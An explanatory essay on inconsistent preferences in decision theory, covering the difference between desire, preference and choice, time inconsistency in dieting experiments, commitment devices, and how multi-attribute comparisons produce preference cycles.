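# Irrational and cyclic preferences, and whether idealised preferences should correct them

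## What a preference is, and how preferences can be inconsistent

In decision theory and economics, a preference is a person's ranking of one option over another. Economists use preferences to explain and predict what people do, and to judge whether a policy leaves people better off by their own standards. Most of this work assumes that each person's preferences form a single ordered list. Often they do not, and economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about how to interpret the inconsistency. Some regard it as a failing in the person. Some think an outsider can work out what she really wants from her inconsistent rankings, and a few would let the outsider act on the answer.

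Suppose one person wants to lose weight and also wants candy. Another, comparing snacks two at a time, prefers a hot dog to chocolate, chocolate to popcorn, and popcorn to a hot dog. Only the second person is inconsistent in the sense that concerns decision theory, though people might call both inconsistent. Explaining why requires distinguishing between desire, preference and choice, which people often conflate in everyday speech.

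### Desire, preference and choice

A desire is a want for one thing in some respect, such as candy for its taste or a lower weight for the sake of health. A person can have many desires at once, even if she cannot satisfy them all. A preference always involves two things, because it ranks one above the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) makes the same distinction between comparative notions and notions such as "good" or "desired" that apply to one item at a time.

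Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends a more demanding definition, on which a preference is a total comparative evaluation. This is a ranking of one option over another that takes into account everything the person thinks relevant. If Jill ranks her options only by how much she would enjoy them, or only by how much good they would do her uncle, the ranking is partial. It doesn't give her preferences unless her own enjoyment or her uncle's benefit is all that matters to her. Hausman insists on this because economists want to infer what Jill will do from what she prefers and what she believes about her options, and the inference fails if her preferences leave out something that also moves her, such as a moral commitment.

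In ordinary talk, people use "prefer" more loosely. The dieter may say that she would prefer the candy but is watching her weight, and mean only that candy tastes better than no candy. This is a partial ranking, based on taste alone. Her preference in Hausman's sense is her ranking after considering taste, weight and everything else she cares about. Hausman allows that such a total ranking may rest on whim or ignorance, and may change when the person thinks again.

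In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams the idea that each person has an underlying set of desires and commitments, and that her preferences ideally reflect what the set as a whole supports. On this view, a person's preference can be mistaken by her own standards, because it may not reflect what she cares about.

A choice is an act, such as taking the hot dog off the counter. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choices, so that economics could do without mental states. His proposal grew into what is called revealed preference theory. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) distinguishes several things the name now covers: a set of tools for deriving utility functions from data on choices, a claim that economists should admit no evidence except choices, and a claim that preferences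 are patterns in choice behaviour. Only the last conflicts with Hausman's definition.

Philosophers have two main objections to the view that preferences are just choices. The first is that choices determine preferences only in combination with beliefs. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado, an observer who concludes that Sam prefers wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly. The second is that the view makes some explanations circular. People say that someone chose the vegetarian dish because she preferred it, but if her preference is just her choice, this means only that she chose it because she chose it.

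Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, answers the objection from belief by describing the options as the person herself sees them. On this description, Sam chose what Sam took to be avocado, so an observer would not wrongly conclude that Sam prefers wasabi. Hausman sees a drawback, which he illustrates with a case from Francesco Guala. Two men eat at the same pizzeria, one because he likes it best and the other because he wrongly thinks his favourite is closed. On Thoma's description they have made different choices, but nobody could tell this by watching them. *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) argues that economics doesn't need the kind of explicit definition of preference that Hausman seeks.

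That may well be true of much of economics. It is harder to accept for anyone who asks whether a corrected ranking matches what a person values, because that question assumes that her choices can differ from her evaluations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists treat a preference as a kind of judgement that explains choice and is not identical to it.

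### Completeness, transitivity and cycles

A person's preferences put options in order if they are complete and transitive. She "weakly prefers" A to B if she prefers A or is indifferent between the two. Her preferences are complete if, for any two options, she weakly prefers at least one to the other. They are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Economists usually impose the same condition on weak preference. In a preference cycle, she strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, with no indifference between any of these pairs.

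The snack eater has such a cycle. She prefers hot dogs to chocolate and chocolate to popcorn, so transitivity requires her to prefer hot dogs to popcorn, but she prefers popcorn to hot dogs. Each preference is fine on its own, and she never ranks the same two snacks both ways in a direct comparison. Her preferences are inconsistent only when all three are taken together.

A gap in a ranking is less serious than a cycle. Someone who has never compared popcorn with rice cakes has incomplete preferences, and many theorists see nothing irrational in that, because they think rationality constrains only the judgements a person actually makes. Most of them, following Richard Jeffrey, do require that she could fill her gaps without breaking transitivity. The snack eater whose preferences are cyclic has no gaps to fill, and she could restore transitivity only by giving up at least one preference she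 already has.

Transitivity can also fail without a cycle of strict preferences. A well-known example uses a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between every cup and its neighbour, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Her indifference is therefore not transitive, but since this results from the limits of her palate, it is a stretch to say that she has contradicted herself.

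Hausman stresses that completeness and transitivity belong to a model of choice, not to the definition of a preference. People's preferences can violate either condition and still be preferences. Donald Davidson was stricter about transitivity. He thought that if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what a measurement of length meant, and that interpreters must likewise read people's preferences as transitive. On his view, an observer who believes he has found a cycle should first suspect his own reading of the person. That is sound advice, but it is harder to accept as a proof that cycles cannot occur, because each of the snack eater's three rankings makes sense when she states it.

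### Why no numbers fit the cycle

Economists usually represent a person's preferences with a utility function, a rule u that assigns each option a number so that she prefers A to B exactly when u(A) is greater than u(B). The numbers represent only her ranking, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. As Hausman points out, utility in this sense is not something she seeks or accumulates. If her preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, such numbers always exist, because we can score each option by how many options she weakly prefers it to.

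For the food cycle they cannot exist. Her three rankings would require:

- u(hot dog) > u(chocolate)
- u(chocolate) > u(popcorn)
- u(popcorn) > u(hot dog)

Read in order, the lines make u(hot dog) greater than u(hot dog), and no number exceeds itself.

Her cyclic preferences also cause trouble when she has to choose. She can easily choose between two snacks, but when all three are available she has no best option, since for each snack there is another she prefers. Suppose she has to eat something and takes the popcorn. Under one simple rule for inferring preferences from choices, an option counts as at least as good as another if the person picks it from at least one menu that contains both. Her choice of popcorn from the three snacks makes popcorn at least as good as chocolate, and her earlier choice of chocolate from the pair makes chocolate at least as good as popcorn. The rule therefore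 records her as indifferent between them, although she would say she prefers chocolate. Here the choice-based view and Hausman's view describe her preferences differently.

Expected utility theory extends this framework to gambles. It keeps completeness and transitivity, adds further conditions, and ranks each gamble by the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The gaps between the utilities now matter as well as their order. Suppose someone consistently ranks a hot dog over chocolate and chocolate over popcorn. If her utilities are 3, 2 and 1, a coin toss between a hot dog and popcorn is worth 2 to her, the same as chocolate for certain. If they are 10, 2 and 1, the toss is worth 5.5, and she should take it over the chocolate. An observer can tell which set of numbers to use from her attitude to such gambles. The snack eater has no utilities, so this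 calculation can't be done for her.

A person can violate expected utility theory without any cycle. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, recount a famous example, Leonard Savage's version of the Allais paradox. People compare $500,000 for certain with a gamble that pays $2,500,000 with probability 0.10, $500,000 with probability 0.89, and otherwise nothing. Many take the certain sum. They then compare an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, and many of the same people go for the larger prize. Set the utility of nothing at zero. Taking the certain sum implies

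u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000) + 0.89 × u($500,000),

and subtracting the last term from both sides leaves

0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000).

That is a preference for the 11 per cent chance, but these people report the opposite. Their two preferences together violate expected utility theory, but the theory gives no reason to revise one rather than the other.

### Four patterns that people call irrational

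Hausman's account of ordinary choice theory includes three conditions besides completeness and transitivity. Preferences are stable, meaning that they stay largely unchanged over the period in question. They are context independent, meaning that they do not shift with the setting or with what else is on offer. They also determine what the person chooses, given her beliefs about what is available. These conditions make it easier to distinguish conflicting desires, rankings that change over time, rankings that change with context, and cycles.

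Conflicting desires don't violate any of the conditions. Suppose the dieter is choosing between no candy, one bar a week, and one bar a day. She might score these options 0, 4 and 6 for taste, and 0, −1 and −8 for their effect on her weight. The sums are 0, 3 and −2, so she ranks a bar a week first, no candy second, and a bar a day last. The figures are arbitrary, and real people rarely do such sums, but they show that one complete and transitive ranking can trade candy against weight. She would still like more candy than she allows herself and faster weight loss than she will get, but neither regret is a sign that her preferences are inconsistent.

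Some philosophers speak of "inconsistent desires", a phrase that can mislead. *On essentially conflicting desires* (2009) uses it for desires that a person cannot all fulfil, and argues that such conflicts are quite common and not especially bad for the person who has them. Feldman and Hazlett go further and hold that it can be reasonable to leave such a conflict unresolved. The dieter's conflict is mild because it depends on candy having calories, and a sweet without them would give her both things she wants. Her desire for candy is not itself an error either. Infante and colleagues consider a two-year-old whose parent rations chocolate for the sake of a balanced diet. The parent may be right to ration it, but the child wants an experience that really is pleasant, and makes no mistake in wanting it.

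If the dieter prefers in the morning to skip the candy, but at night prefers to eat it, her ranking changes over time. This violates stability, though each ranking may be internally consistent.

A context-dependent preference changes with features of the situation that the person herself regards as irrelevant. Whether a man prefers one scoop of ice cream or two may depend on how large a dinner he has had and whether his stomach is upset, but he cares about these things, so they belong in the description of his options. Two scoops after a large dinner is a different option from two scoops on an empty stomach. Infante and colleagues describe a contrasting case, an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998) in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later, from a menu that included apples and Mars bars. With the hour of delivery held constant, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy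 snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. Hunger at the moment of eating is a fair reason to want a Mars bar, but hunger a week beforehand is hard to defend as one.

A person can have cyclic preferences at a single time and in a single setting. The snack eater, for example, can affirm all three of her rankings at once. Thoma's *The precision fallacy* gives a more serious example, a cycle among three flats that differ in size, length of commute and distance from nature. An observer cannot easily tell whether choices on three different days form a cycle because the person has cyclic preferences, because she changed her mind in between, or because the setting swayed her.

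None of this settles which preference an inconsistent person should give up. As Infante and colleagues remark of the snack experiment, being hungry a week before eating a snack is a poor reason for choosing it, but that leaves open whether the apple or the Mars bar is the more rational choice. The food cycle leaves the same kind of question open. If she reverses her preference for popcorn over the hot dog, the hot dog comes out on top. If she instead reverses her preference for the hot dog over chocolate, chocolate does, and if she reverses her preference for chocolate over popcorn, popcorn does. Each change would make her consistent but contradict something she sincerely prefers, so it remains unclear what she values.

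## Wanting to lose weight and wanting candy

A dieter who wants candy and also wants to lose weight can still rank her options consistently. Her ranking becomes inconsistent when it depends on how soon she could eat the candy. Suppose a colleague takes snack orders on Monday for the following Monday, and she declines the candy. When he brings the snacks round a week later, she takes a candy bar. Both times she was choosing between having candy on the second Monday and not having it, but she ranked the two options in opposite orders. Economists call this time inconsistency. It isn't a preference cycle, because she never holds both rankings at once.

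### Why the delay matters

People usually count a benefit for less the later it comes, which economists call discounting. A common model of the dieter's reversal is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Phelps and Pollak proposed in 1968 and David Laibson took up in the 1990s. The value of an option to someone choosing now is

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the utility she gets immediately, u₁ the utility one period later, and so on. The factor δ stands for ordinary impatience and shrinks utility by the same proportion with each period of delay. The factor β applies once to all later utility. Neither factor is greater than 1.

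In this example, δ is 1 and β is 0.6. The dieter gains 5 units of utility when she eats the candy and loses 7 later, and going without is worth 0. A week ahead, both the pleasure and the loss lie in the future, so the candy is worth 0.6 × (5 − 7) = −1.2, and she refuses it. When the tray arrives, the pleasure is immediate and only the loss is discounted. The candy is now worth 5 − 0.6 × 7 = 0.8, and she eats it. With these utilities, any β below 5/7 produces the same reversal.

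Impatience alone would not produce this reversal. If β is 1, δ is 0.7, and the cost falls one period after the pleasure, then on the day the candy is worth 5 − 0.7 × 7 = 0.1, so she eats it. A week earlier, she would have multiplied both the pleasure and the cost by the same further fraction. The total would still have been positive, so she would have ordered the candy, consistent with her later choice.

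### Snacks in Amsterdam and groceries in Chicago

The workers who ordered free snacks a week ahead, some hungry and some just after lunch, also took part in almost exactly this test. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) took orders for fruit or a less healthy snack from 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. A week later the researchers returned at the promised hour and, without mentioning the earlier choice, asked each person which snack they wanted right away.

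| Hour of planning | Hour of delivery | Planned fruit | Took fruit on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late afternoon | Late afternoon | 22% | about 8% |
| After lunch | Late afternoon | about 45% | about 12% |
| Late afternoon | After lunch | 56% | about 18% |
| After lunch | After lunch | 74% | about 30% |

Ninety-nine of the 200 planned to have fruit, but only about 34 of the 200 took it. Roughly 70 of the 99 switched to something less healthy, while about five of the other 101 switched to fruit.

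The people in the top and bottom rows of the table switched snacks even though they planned at the same time of day as they ate and were, on average, equally hungry on both occasions. So an inability to imagine being hungry when full can't be the whole reason people plan badly. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. These smokers know how strong the craving is, because they are feeling it as they make the promise. Many people in the study felt that they ought to take the snack they had ordered, and the researchers reminded them that they could have anything. This may have encouraged some to switch, which makes the size of the effect harder to judge.

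The effect is smaller in grocery shopping. Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, worked with shops in low-income districts of Chicago and Los Angeles to offer 389 customers free home deliveries. Each customer filled a ten-dollar basket from a list of 20 foods, half of them fruit and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks. A week later, the delivery person brought the basket and unexpectedly offered up to four exchanges for other foods on the list. When customers could not rule out exchanges beforehand, 46 per cent made at least one. Exchanges changed the balance between produce and snacks in 112 baskets, and 96 of those ended up with less produce.

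On average, though, a basket lost only about a fifth of one item of fruit or vegetables and gained about 60 calories on a base of several thousand. Customers also ate most of the food over the following days, so they may have been less tempted than people in the Amsterdam offices. The changes were in the same direction in both experiments.

### Whether a consistent person would do the same

Both experiments compare a choice someone made a week ahead with one she made on the day, and her circumstances can change in between. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, argue that this makes most such reversals compatible with consistent preferences. When a person chooses between two snacks, her choices rule out time consistency only if her ranking on the day is always the reverse of her ranking in advance. That was not the case in Amsterdam, where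 nearly 30 of the 99 people who planned to take fruit did take it.

In the 2022 working version of the paper, Strack and Taubinsky construct a population that would behave much as the Amsterdam workers did. Each day, each person has a 20 per cent chance of feeling so full that fruit is better than chocolate by 5 units of utility. Otherwise chocolate is better by 1. Someone who can't tell in advance how she will feel should order fruit, because the expected advantage of chocolate is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. If 38 per cent of people are in this position and the rest know a week ahead how they will feel, everyone in the first group orders fruit and so does a fifth of the second, about 50 per cent in all. On the day, only 20 per cent want fruit. About 30 per cent of the population has switched from fruit to chocolate and nobody has switched the other way, although no one's values have changed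 and no one has given in to temptation.

Sadoff and colleagues had anticipated a version of this worry. They reasoned that random changes in circumstances should not push exchanges in any particular direction, and their statistical tests reject the hypothesis that the exchanges arose by chance. But the tests assume that the random influences on how much people want each food average out to zero and are equally spread for every food. In the population with the occasional very full stomach, random changes do push exchanges in one direction, because people plan for the bad outcome and usually escape it. This can happen even when the changes are symmetric. In a 2021 version of their paper, Strack and Taubinsky give a second example, in which fruit is better than chocolate by 3 on half of all days and worse by 1 on the other half. A sensible planner orders fruit every time and switches to chocolate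 half the time.

People's tastes seem to vary a good deal from one occasion to another. If exchanges came from a fixed trait such as a low β, the same customers should have made them every week. Strack and Taubinsky report that in the grocery data, the correlation between a person's tendency to switch towards unhealthy food on one occasion and on another was between 0.2 and 0.33. Stable differences between people therefore explain at most about 11 per cent of the variation.

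None of this proves that the workers and shoppers were consistent, and Strack and Taubinsky don't claim it does. They think it is unlikely to be a coincidence that, in most of these studies, people revise their plans towards whatever is more immediately gratifying. But the data cannot provide a reliable estimate of β, because the estimate depends on what people are assumed to learn during the week.

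An experimenter could do better by asking people how much they would pay for their choice, which the Amsterdam researchers did not do. Suppose that a week ahead, someone would pay $1 to have fruit instead of chocolate. On the day, she would pay $1 to have chocolate instead in four cases out of five, and $5 to have fruit in the fifth. On average, fruit is then worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more to her than chocolate. If hunger doesn't affect what money is worth to her, she is inconsistent, because this average should equal the $1 she offered in advance.

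### What the candy eater might value

Suppose that nothing the dieter learned during the week explains why she ate the candy, and that her β is 0.6. The two numbers, −1.2 and 0.8, predict her behaviour, but we can't tell from them what she thinks of the candy while she is eating it, which matters a great deal for any claim about what she values.

She may be weak-willed. With the bar in her hand, she still judges that, all things considered, it would be better not to eat it, but she eats it anyway. In *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, Ainslie traces back to Plato the observation that people tend to act against what they see as their rational interests. If this is what happened, the 0.8 measures how strongly the candy attracts her, not how she ranks it. In Hausman's sense of the word, she preferred no candy on both Mondays, but her choice did not follow her preference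 as it usually would. An observer who says that she values losing weight more than candy is simply agreeing with her.

Or she may have changed her mind. When the tray arrives, she thinks about the taste, her weight and everything else that matters to her, and ranks the candy first without reservation. Her choice then matches her preference on each Monday, but her preferences on the two days conflict. An observer can say what she preferred on either day, but can't attribute a single ranking to her across both. By contrast, if she takes the candy because she unexpectedly missed lunch, she is applying the same values to new facts, and someone who knew those values could have told her a week earlier what she would want if she missed lunch.

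In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires, which he called second-order desires. The dieter may want candy and also want not to want it, or at least want the craving not to determine what she does. Frankfurt's best-known example is a drug addict who hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to resist it, and he wants the second desire to win. When he takes the drug anyway, he feels that something other than himself has moved him. If the dieter is like this addict, eating the candy is poor evidence about her values, however strong the craving, because she wanted her desire to resist it to win.

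Second-order desires probably don't always deserve this much weight. Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still just a desire, and that its higher order gives it no special claim to represent what a person values. The dieter might wish she didn't want candy only because her friends are thin, and might care little about the wish once she noticed its source. The wish helps to show what she values if she would stand by it after thinking about it, but then it does so because of her considered judgement rather than its higher order.

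The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a model in 2001 in which she need not be inconsistent at all. In their model, people care about which options are in front of them as well as which one they take, because turning down a tempting option is unpleasant. Each item x has an ordinary utility u(x) and a temptation value v(x). If t is the most tempting item available, choosing x gives her

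u(x) − [v(t) − v(x)],

where the bracket is the cost of resisting t. Let no candy have an ordinary utility of 0 and a temptation value of 0. Let candy have an ordinary utility of 5 − 7 = −2 and a temptation value of 3. If there is no candy on the tray, she gets 0. If there is candy and she refuses it, she gets 0 − 3 = −3. If she eats it, there is nothing left to resist and she gets −2. So she would prefer that the tray had no candy on it, and she eats the candy when it is there, and her preferences have been the same all along. On this account, a friend who talked her out of eating the bar but left it on her desk would make her worse off by her own standards.

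All four accounts are consistent with her ordering no candy and then eating some. To tell them apart, an observer would have to ask her what she was thinking as she ate. She might say that she shouldn't be doing it, that she had reconsidered, or that refusing would have ruined her afternoon. People's explanations of their own conduct are not always reliable, but her choices alone can't show which account is right.

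### Whether the plan has authority

Economists often describe the dieter as two people, a planning self and an eating self, and measure her welfare by the planner's preferences. Sadoff and colleagues say the usual justification is that departures from the plan are mistakes, and they call this "simply tradition".

There are reasons to accept the traditional view. A week ahead, she gives the pleasure and the harm equal weight, and the harm is larger. She holds this view every day until the candy arrives, so her preference for eating it is a brief exception. She will probably also regret eating it, but regret is weaker support than it seems. The pleasure is over by the time the harm arrives, so she could wish she had abstained even from a candy bar that gave her 9 units of pleasure and did her only 7 units of harm.

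One argument against the planner is that she gives up nothing today by making the plan. As Read and van Leeuwen put it, people in her position will demand self-control from their future selves that they won't exercise now. If refusing candy is unpleasant, as it is in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the planner may be overlooking discomfort that only the eater will feel.

The planner's judgement also varies with her circumstances. Among the Amsterdam workers who were going to eat in the late afternoon, having recently eaten lunch roughly doubled the share who planned to have fruit. Infante and colleagues mention a related effect, that whatever people are attending to tends to seem more important than it is. Candy on a tray may have this effect on the eater, but a person planning a diet is thinking about her weight, and she may exaggerate its importance in the same way.

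The dieter's appetite or plans may also have changed by the time they eat, and they didn't know this when they planned their diet.

Sadoff and colleagues tried to find out which self chooses better by using the choices on which both agree. They took the foods that a customer either always kept in the basket or always left out, estimated from these how much she valued features such as being a fruit or a vegetable, and used the estimates to judge her exchanges. By this measure, half of the customers who made exchanges ended up worse off, so the planner was right about half the time. This result depends on a statistical model of what people want from food.

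So there is little reason to favour the plan by default. If the dieter is weak-willed, there is good reason to think the plan represents her, because she still agrees with it while she is eating. If she has changed her mind with all the relevant facts in view, the plan isn't more truly hers just because she made it earlier or at a distance. Even when the plan does represent her, whether someone else may hold her to it is a separate question.

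### What commitment devices show

People sometimes restrict their own future choices. The dieter might ask her colleague to leave the candy off the tray, just as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Economists call such an arrangement a commitment device. They are interested in who wants one, because asking for fewer options suggests that a person expects to misuse them. Someone who is merely unsure what she will want has no reason to give up an option, since she can always ignore it.

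Sadoff and colleagues offered their customers a simple device of this kind. After the first delivery, customers could choose whether to keep the option of making exchanges or commit to what they had ordered. Fifty-three per cent chose to commit at least once. Customers who had made exchanges earlier had the most obvious use for the device, but they were less likely to accept it (44 per cent, against 60 per cent of those who had not made exchanges). The offer had no statistically detectable effect on the food that people ended up with, largely because most of those who accepted it would have kept to their orders anyway.

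Sadoff and colleagues suggest that people with the worst self-control problems are the least aware of them. But several earlier studies they cite found a weak correlation in the opposite direction, so the pattern may not hold generally. Another possible explanation, less favourable to the device, is that customers who had swapped carrots for crisps were glad they did and wanted to be able to do it again.

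Accepting the device is just as hard to interpret, because it was free and a customer who never expected to make an exchange lost nothing by ruling one out. A third of customers in Chicago accepted, compared with 78 per cent in Los Angeles. The researchers asked customers in Chicago by telephone a few days before the delivery, but asked those in Los Angeles in person, just after they had ordered, and with different wording. They acknowledge that some people in Chicago may have agreed to save the delivery person trouble.

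Strack and Taubinsky wrote in 2021 that accepting a commitment device is unambiguous evidence against time consistency. By 2022, they had accepted that this evidence can mislead in both directions. Some people accept a device because of noise, which is random variation in choices that doesn't reflect a change in their preferences. Others fully foresee their own inconsistency but refuse because they also expect surprises and want to stay flexible.

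A dieter's wish to be bound can be sincere and well informed and still have more than one explanation. If her β is 0.6 and she knows it, she will want the candy off the tray because she expects to eat it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she may want it off the tray even though she would resist. If the temptation value of candy is lowered from 3 to 1, refusing it gives her −1 and eating it gives her −2, so she refuses, but she would still prefer an empty tray, which gives her 0. Some of the customers who had never made an exchange and still chose to be bound may have been like her. On either account, the planner asks for the device. Ulysses knew that he would want to steer for the rocks, and the ropes enforced the preference he had when he gave the order.

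## How a preference cycle comes about

The snack eater holds her three rankings at the same time, so neither a delay nor a change of mind can explain why they form a circle. A likelier explanation is the way she compares the snacks. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) distinguished two ways of choosing between options that differ in several respects. She can give each snack its own overall value and take the one with the higher value, or she can compare two snacks in one respect after another and combine the results. Only the second method can produce a cycle, because numbers can't be arranged in a circle where each is higher than the next.

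Tversky thought that people often compare options side by side because it is easier. Someone choosing between two houses may feel that the differences in style and location cancel out, and then only have to decide whether the larger house is worth the extra money. To value the houses separately, she would have to combine size, style and location into a single figure for each. He also thought that the way people receive information affects how they compare. Voters who hear each candidate set out a whole programme tend to form an overall view of each, while voters who hear the candidates debate one issue at a time tend to compare them issue by issue.

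### Counting advantages

Suppose the snack eater cares equally about whether a snack is filling, low in calories and sweet, and scores the snacks as follows, where 3 is best.

| | Filling | Low in calories | Sweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot dog | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Chocolate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Popcorn | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose someone compares snacks by how filling they are, how sweet they are and how few calories they have, and prefers whichever snack is better in more of these respects. A hot dog is more filling than chocolate and has fewer calories, so she prefers the hot dog. Chocolate is more filling and sweeter than popcorn, so she prefers the chocolate. But popcorn is sweeter than a hot dog and has fewer calories, so she prefers popcorn to the hot dog, and her preferences form a cycle.

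The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in voting in 1785. Three voters can each rank three candidates consistently while one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third majority prefers C to A. In the snack eater's case, the three attributes take the place of the voters. Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* gives the example of a person who compares three universities on research, teaching and outside influence and ends up with the same kind of cycle.

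The mathematician Kenneth May argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that such circles are to be expected when people judge by many criteria. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) describes his experiment, in which 62 college students chose between hypothetical marriage partners two at a time. Candidate A was very intelligent, plain and well off. B was intelligent, very good looking and poor. C was fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. As in the food table, A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A in two respects out of three.

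Seventeen of the students preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and none had the opposite cycle. Careless answers should have produced cycles in both directions. If each of the 17 had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all of them agreeing would have been about 1 in 65,000. The other 45 students had no cycle, and 21 of them ranked the candidates by intelligence alone. So only a minority counted advantages, even though the candidates were perfectly suited to that method. The choices were also hypothetical. *Transitive Mate Preferences* reports a more recent experiment on romantic partners, in which models that rule out cycles described people's repeated choices better overall than models that allow them.

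Requiring a larger majority doesn't prevent cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone comparing options in twelve equally important respects, who knows only which option is better in each. With twelve options, each can be better than the next in eleven respects, and the last better than the first in eleven. The person's preferences will then form a cycle if they draw the very tempting conclusion that an option better in eleven of the twelve respects is the better option.

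### Differences too small to taste

The coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar, and whose indifference is therefore not transitive, comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956). His version has 401 cups, with the sugar increasing from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube.

Luce called the resulting pattern of preferences a semiorder. When the number of options is finite, a person's preferences form a semiorder exactly when some utility function u and some fixed threshold δ, greater than zero, fit the following rule, a result that Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, credits to Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes:

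she prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ.

If neither option is better by more than δ, she is indifferent. Suppose each step in sweetness lowers a cup's utility by 1 and δ is 50. She is then indifferent between cup 0 and cup 50, and between cup 50 and cup 100, but she prefers cup 0 to cup 100.

But her strict preferences can't form a cycle. If she prefers x to y and y to z, then u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than δ, and u(y) exceeds u(z) by more than δ. So u(x) exceeds u(z) by more than 2δ, and she prefers x to z. The drinker always has a best cup, or several equally good ones, and unlike the snack eater, she can choose from the whole set without giving up any preference.

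We can turn her indifference into a strict cycle by adding a second consideration, such as a cent for each step up in sweetness. Each cup tastes the same to her as the one before but comes with an extra cent, so she prefers it. But after 400 steps she has four dollars and a cup she finds sickly, and she may well prefer the first cup with no money. The philosopher Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who accepts payment for each imperceptible increase in an electric current, is a well-known case of the same kind.

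### Ignoring small differences

People may also ignore differences they can perceive. Tversky described a rule for doing this, which he called a lexicographic semiorder. A person first compares two options on the feature that matters most to her. If they differ by more than some threshold, she chooses the one that is better on that feature, whatever its other features. Otherwise, she treats them as equal on that feature and decides by the next most important one. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Under Tversky's rule, the second feature also decides when the options are merely close on the first.

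The snack eater's cycle could arise this way too. Suppose she chooses the cheaper of two snacks unless their prices differ by 50 cents or less, in which case she chooses the more filling one. Popcorn costs $2.00, chocolate $2.40 and a hot dog $2.80. She takes the hot dog over chocolate because it is more filling and costs only 40 cents more. She takes chocolate over popcorn for the same reason. But the hot dog costs 80 cents more than popcorn, so between those two she takes the popcorn.

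Tversky designed five lotteries to bring out this pattern. Each pays a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing.

| Lottery | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He printed the prizes as figures but showed the chances only as black sectors on a disc, which made small differences in the chances harder to judge. Suppose a person chooses the gamble with the better chance of winning, unless the chances differ by 2/24 or less, in which case she chooses the larger prize. She prefers a to b, because their chances differ by only 1/24 and a has the larger prize. She also prefers b to d, because their chances differ by 2/24 and b has the larger prize. But the chances of a and d differ by 3/24, so she prefers d, which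 offers the better chance, to a.

Whether she has a cycle depends on her threshold. If she ignores differences of up to 3/24, the chance of winning decides only between a and e. She then has a cycle, because she prefers e to a but the larger prize in every other pair. If she ignores only differences of up to 1/24, she has a cycle among a, b and c. Her preferences are transitive if her threshold is 4/24 or more, since she always takes the larger prize, or if she ignores nothing, since she always takes the better chance.

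Several of the Harvard students Tversky tested chose in roughly this way, though later researchers have disputed how many of them really had cyclic preferences. One student said he took the higher payoff when two gambles were nearly alike and the higher probability when they were very different. When Tversky asked whether choosing like this might make his preferences intransitive, the student didn't think so but wasn't sure.

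### Weighing differences

A person can also end up in a cycle without ignoring anything. In what Tversky called the additive difference model, she compares two options in each respect, decides how much each difference counts, and adds up the results. She prefers x to y exactly when

f₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + f₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … > 0.

Here u₁(x) is how good x is in the first respect, and f₁ converts a difference in that respect into a weight. Larger differences always get more weight, and a disadvantage counts against an option exactly as much as an equal advantage counts in its favour.

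Suppose the snack eater uses the scores in the food table, but a gap of 2 points counts as 3 and a gap of 1 still counts as 1. Compared with chocolate, a hot dog is 1 point better for being filling, 1 point better for calories and 2 points worse for sweetness, which gives 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so she prefers chocolate. Compared with popcorn, chocolate gets 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so she prefers popcorn. Compared with a hot dog, popcorn gets −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, so she prefers the hot dog. Her preferences again form a cycle, but it runs the other way because one large advantage now outweighs two small ones.

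If a gap of 2 counted as exactly 2, every comparison would come to zero and she would be indifferent among all three snacks. She would have her original cycle if it counted as less than 2. Counting advantages is an extreme case of counting larger gaps for less than their size, because every gap counts as 1.

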